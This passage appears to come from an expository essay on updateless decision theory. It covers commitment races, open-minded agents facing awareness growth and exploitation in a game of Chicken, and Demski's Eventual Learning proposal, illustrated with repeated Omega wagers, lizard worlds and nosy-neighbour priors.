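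Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said he had called them scared of information only to make the post easier for lay readers. The trade-off he means is about how an agent's acts should depend on what it knows. The Chicken example supports this, because when *p* is 5%, Alice crashes into her opponent even after learning that he is stubborn. Soto also accepts that updateless choice is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximise expected value by its prior. But he expects such agents to do worse on average in complicated environments, because they can get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate.

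Another commenter suggested that agents could avoid the race by rewarding openness. Alice could design her decision rule so that her opponent does best by visibly doing his part in an outcome that is good for both of them. Soto answered that Alice would first have to think about what other agents will do, and a race can make this look too risky. He allowed that the design could still work if the agents started out confident enough that thinking about each other was safe. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to find a way to coordinate, but Soto has seen no convincing argument that their priors or ideas of fairness would be similar enough for that.

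### Thinking of something new

So far Alice has known that her opponent might be stubborn, and only had to estimate how likely that was. Now suppose the idea has never occurred to her. She plans to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve. Then the predictor dares, and for the first time she thinks of an opponent who would dare whatever she did.

Alice's problem now is awareness growth, which is different from updating. Updating only rules out possibilities already in her prior. That prior covered only normal predictors, so updating can't give stubborn ones any probability, and she needs a new prior.

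The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when people think of a new possibility, they should keep the relative probabilities of those they already had in mind. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality doesn't always require this. For example, someone might consider a late parcel as likely to be lost as delayed, and then think of a postal strike. The possibility of a strike is a reason to think delay more likely than loss, so the old ratio should change. The rule wouldn't help Alice anyway. It doesn't determine how probable the new possibility is, and she has no ratio to keep because she had only one kind of opponent in mind before.

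Macé and colleagues describe two ways an updateless agent can respond when it thinks of a new possibility. A closed-minded agent keeps the policy it chose before it thought of that possibility. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then switches to the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

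Macé and colleagues leave open how to set the new prior. If Alice divides the probability equally between the two kinds of opponent, *p* is 1/2, so she should swerve. They find it slightly more realistic for her to consider how other agents came to be as they are, for instance whether evolution could have produced some that like to crash. If she concludes that *p* is 5%, she should still dare.

| Probability she should have given a stubborn opponent | Updated choice | Closed-minded | Open-minded |
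|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Swerve | Dare | Dare |
| 50% | Swerve | Dare | Swerve |

The predictor's move therefore only makes open-minded Alice think of a new possibility. She judges its probability as if the game had not begun, so she doesn't treat the move as evidence about what kind of opponent the predictor is.

Closed-mindedness is risky because the agent may have overlooked something important. It can also leave the agent without instructions, for example if the agent discovers a rule that forbids the act it had planned. Macé and colleagues don't think this lack of instructions is a serious problem, since the agent could do whatever is closest to its plan. Alice might also protect herself by reserving some probability for things she hasn't thought of. That could make her more cautious about committing herself, but once she thinks of stubborn opponents, she still has to decide whether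 to revise her policy.

### Exploiting an open mind

Suppose Alice is open-minded and would settle on *p* = 1/2. A normal predictor can work out that if he dares, she will think of stubborn opponents and swerve, so he dares. If she were closed-minded, he would swerve.

| Policy once she has thought of stubborn opponents | Against a normal predictor | Against a stubborn one | Expected value at *p* = 1/2 |
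|---|---|---|---|
| Keep daring | He swerves: 0 | Crash: −10 | −5 |
| Swerve | He dares: −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an opponent both gains by making it aware of something and does so in a case where the agent's new policy does worse against that opponent than its old one would have. Open-minded Alice is exploitable because she gets −1 against the normal predictor when she could have had 0. Closed-minded Alice is not exploitable, but her policy is far from ex ante optimal according to the prior she now accepts.

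No rule can avoid both faults in this game. Both kinds of opponent dare, so Alice has to respond to both in the same way. If she swerves, the normal predictor exploits her, and if she dares, her expected value is −5, compared with −1 for swerving. The same conflict can arise whenever an opponent can raise a possibility that changes the agent's mind in the opponent's favour, and the change is bad for the agent against that opponent but good on average across the opponents it might face.

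This assumes that Alice can't randomise. Suppose she can, and the predictor has the same payoffs as she does but can't foresee the outcome of her randomising. A policy of daring slightly more than one time in ten would then make a normal predictor swerve. At *p* = 1/2, this policy has an expected value of about −0.95, slightly better than always swerving. But if *p* is above about 0.53, always swerving is best again, and Alice is again exploitable.

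Macé and colleagues also consider a compromise, in which an agent is open-minded except where that would make it exploitable. Under this compromise, Alice would keep daring in this game, with an expected value of −5. They think this gives too much importance to avoiding exploitation, and prefer the fully open-minded version. Comparing Alice with a version of her who knew about stubborn opponents from the beginning supports their view. At *p* = 1/2, that version would also plan to swerve, and normal predictors would exploit that. Alice loses to normal predictors because stubborn opponents are common enough to make swerving worthwhile, regardless of when she thinks of them.

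An agent's open-mindedness does give others a reason to behave stubbornly, since an open-minded agent who sees them may decide that stubborn opponents were more likely than it had thought. The race to commit could therefore continue as a race to influence other agents' priors. How serious this is depends on how agents set their priors. If Alice bases hers on general facts about how agents come to exist, one opponent's stubbornness can make her aware that such opponents are possible, but it shouldn't raise her probability for them much.

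An open-minded agent might also want to become closed-minded later. Macé and colleagues mention three possible reasons: staying open-minded takes more computation, it could lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it now rejects, and other agents may find a fixed policy easier to predict, which makes it a more effective commitment.

### A repeated wager on one coin

Open-minded Alice changes her policy only when she thinks of something new. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that an updateless agent may also need to stop giving weight to possibilities it has long known to be false. In the paper's example, Omega asks for $100 after a coin lands tails, and the agent pays. A week later Omega asks again, based on the same toss, and it will keep returning every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 each week, provided it predicted that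 the agent would have paid that week after tails.

Each payment is as good a deal as the first when judged by the prior, so an updateless agent never stops paying. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of the $1 million it would have received if the coin had landed heads. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once would feel like fools by then, especially if Omega were using a digit of pi instead of a coin. Some readers didn't feel this way, and one compared the game to an ordinary mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example works only on people who already share his intuition.

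He thinks another example is more persuasive. Imagine an agent whose prior gave it a 50% chance of ending up on Earth and a 50% chance of ending up in a world run by lizards, who reward agents for following updated choice. Suppose the lizards give $1 million to agents that would refuse to pay Omega on Earth. By the prior, a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, and paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. The agent finds itself on Earth, is certain there are no lizards, and still refuses to pay because of them. It would do the same if its prior had given the lizards only a 1% chance.

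So when people say that updateless agents pay in the mugging, they are assuming that the prior contains nothing like the lizards. Demski thinks this is a big assumption, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior includes many strange worlds. One commenter objected that an agent that updates can have a similar problem, for instance if it believes that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski answered that updateless agents have both problems, and that the lizards are harder to deal with. Another commenter suggested that worlds that reward refusing might cancel out with worlds that reward paying. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but still thought that with a broad prior, imaginary worlds would often influence an updateless agent more than what it knew about the real one.

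He suggests a condition called Eventual Learning. The agent always chooses the policy that is best according to a prior updated on its older observations, and every observation eventually becomes old enough to be included. If the delay is ten weeks, the agent in the repeated wager pays for ten weeks, losing $1,000, then treats tails as settled and stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because the latest toss is never old enough. The agent stops worrying about the lizards ten weeks after learning that it is on Earth.

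This goes further than the proposal by Macé and colleagues. In a comment on Demski's post, one of them explained that under their proposal an agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or rethinks how to set priors. Omega's repeated visits need not prompt either, so an agent that was open-minded only in that sense could keep paying forever.

Eventual Learning also has the drawback that, before the toss, the agent would want to bind itself to keep paying, because it expects to do best by paying every week. Demski replies, in a dialogue with an imaginary critic, that this matters only if the agent is right to trust its prior. He adds that nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their own decision rule. The theorems he later published with Hsia and Rapoport don't resolve his objection about bad priors, because they too rely on the agent's own prior. He doesn't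 necessarily endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and uses it mainly to show that updateless choice can prevent learning.

### Learning which prior is correct

Demski's main argument for open-mindedness is that we don't know exactly what our own prior is, or what it should be. Suppose we were building an updateless AI and wanted it to use the human prior, but had only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. If the AI could find out which was right, we would want it to do so and use that one rather than compromise between them forever. Demski thinks we are in the same position, so we should update on evidence about which prior is correct, even if we remain updateless about things like coin tosses.

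A commenter objected that an ordinary updateless agent can already do this. If one envelope holds $100, another leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which, the best policy is to do the calculation and open the envelope with the $100. Demski agreed that this works when each hypothesis places value only on what happens in its own world. It can fail when some hypotheses also place value on what happens in other worlds, which he calls "nosy neighbours".

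In his example, an AI doesn't know whether it should value rainbows or puppies, and gives each a probability of one half. It will find out which is right before it acts. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. If the hypotheses are nosy, each counts what the AI would make in both possible worlds:

| Policy | Expected value with ordinary hypotheses | Expected value with nosy neighbours |
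|---|---|---|
| Make whichever turns out to matter | (100 + 90)/2 = 95 | (100 + 90)/2 = 95 |
| Always make rainbows | (100 + 0)/2 = 50 | (200 + 0)/2 = 100 |
| Always make puppies | (0 + 90)/2 = 45 | (0 + 180)/2 = 90 |
| Make whichever turns out not to matter | 0 | (100 + 90)/2 = 95 |

If the AI's prior includes nosy-neighbour hypotheses, it makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter. The commenter doubted that such hypotheses make sense. Demski thinks they can, but says his argument doesn't depend on whether they do. A broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which an agent may be unable to exclude without learning.

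He also considers treating the choice of policy as a bargain between the agent's possible situations. Suppose the agent starts with $500, Omega will ask for $100 five times on the same toss, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth after heads and after tails, as in Nash bargaining:

| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
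| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. This matches the feeling that one should help the other possibility up to a point, and Demski hopes that a similar approach would limit the influence of "greedy" possibilities like the lizards. But an ordinary updateless agent with a fair coin and a utility equal to the logarithm of its wealth would also pay exactly twice, without any bargaining, because maximising the product is the same as maximising the average logarithm. Demski also admits that the agent after tails has no reason to join a bargain over this wager alone, since the agent after heads has nothing to offer it. The bargain would also have to include wagers in which the agent after tails gains.
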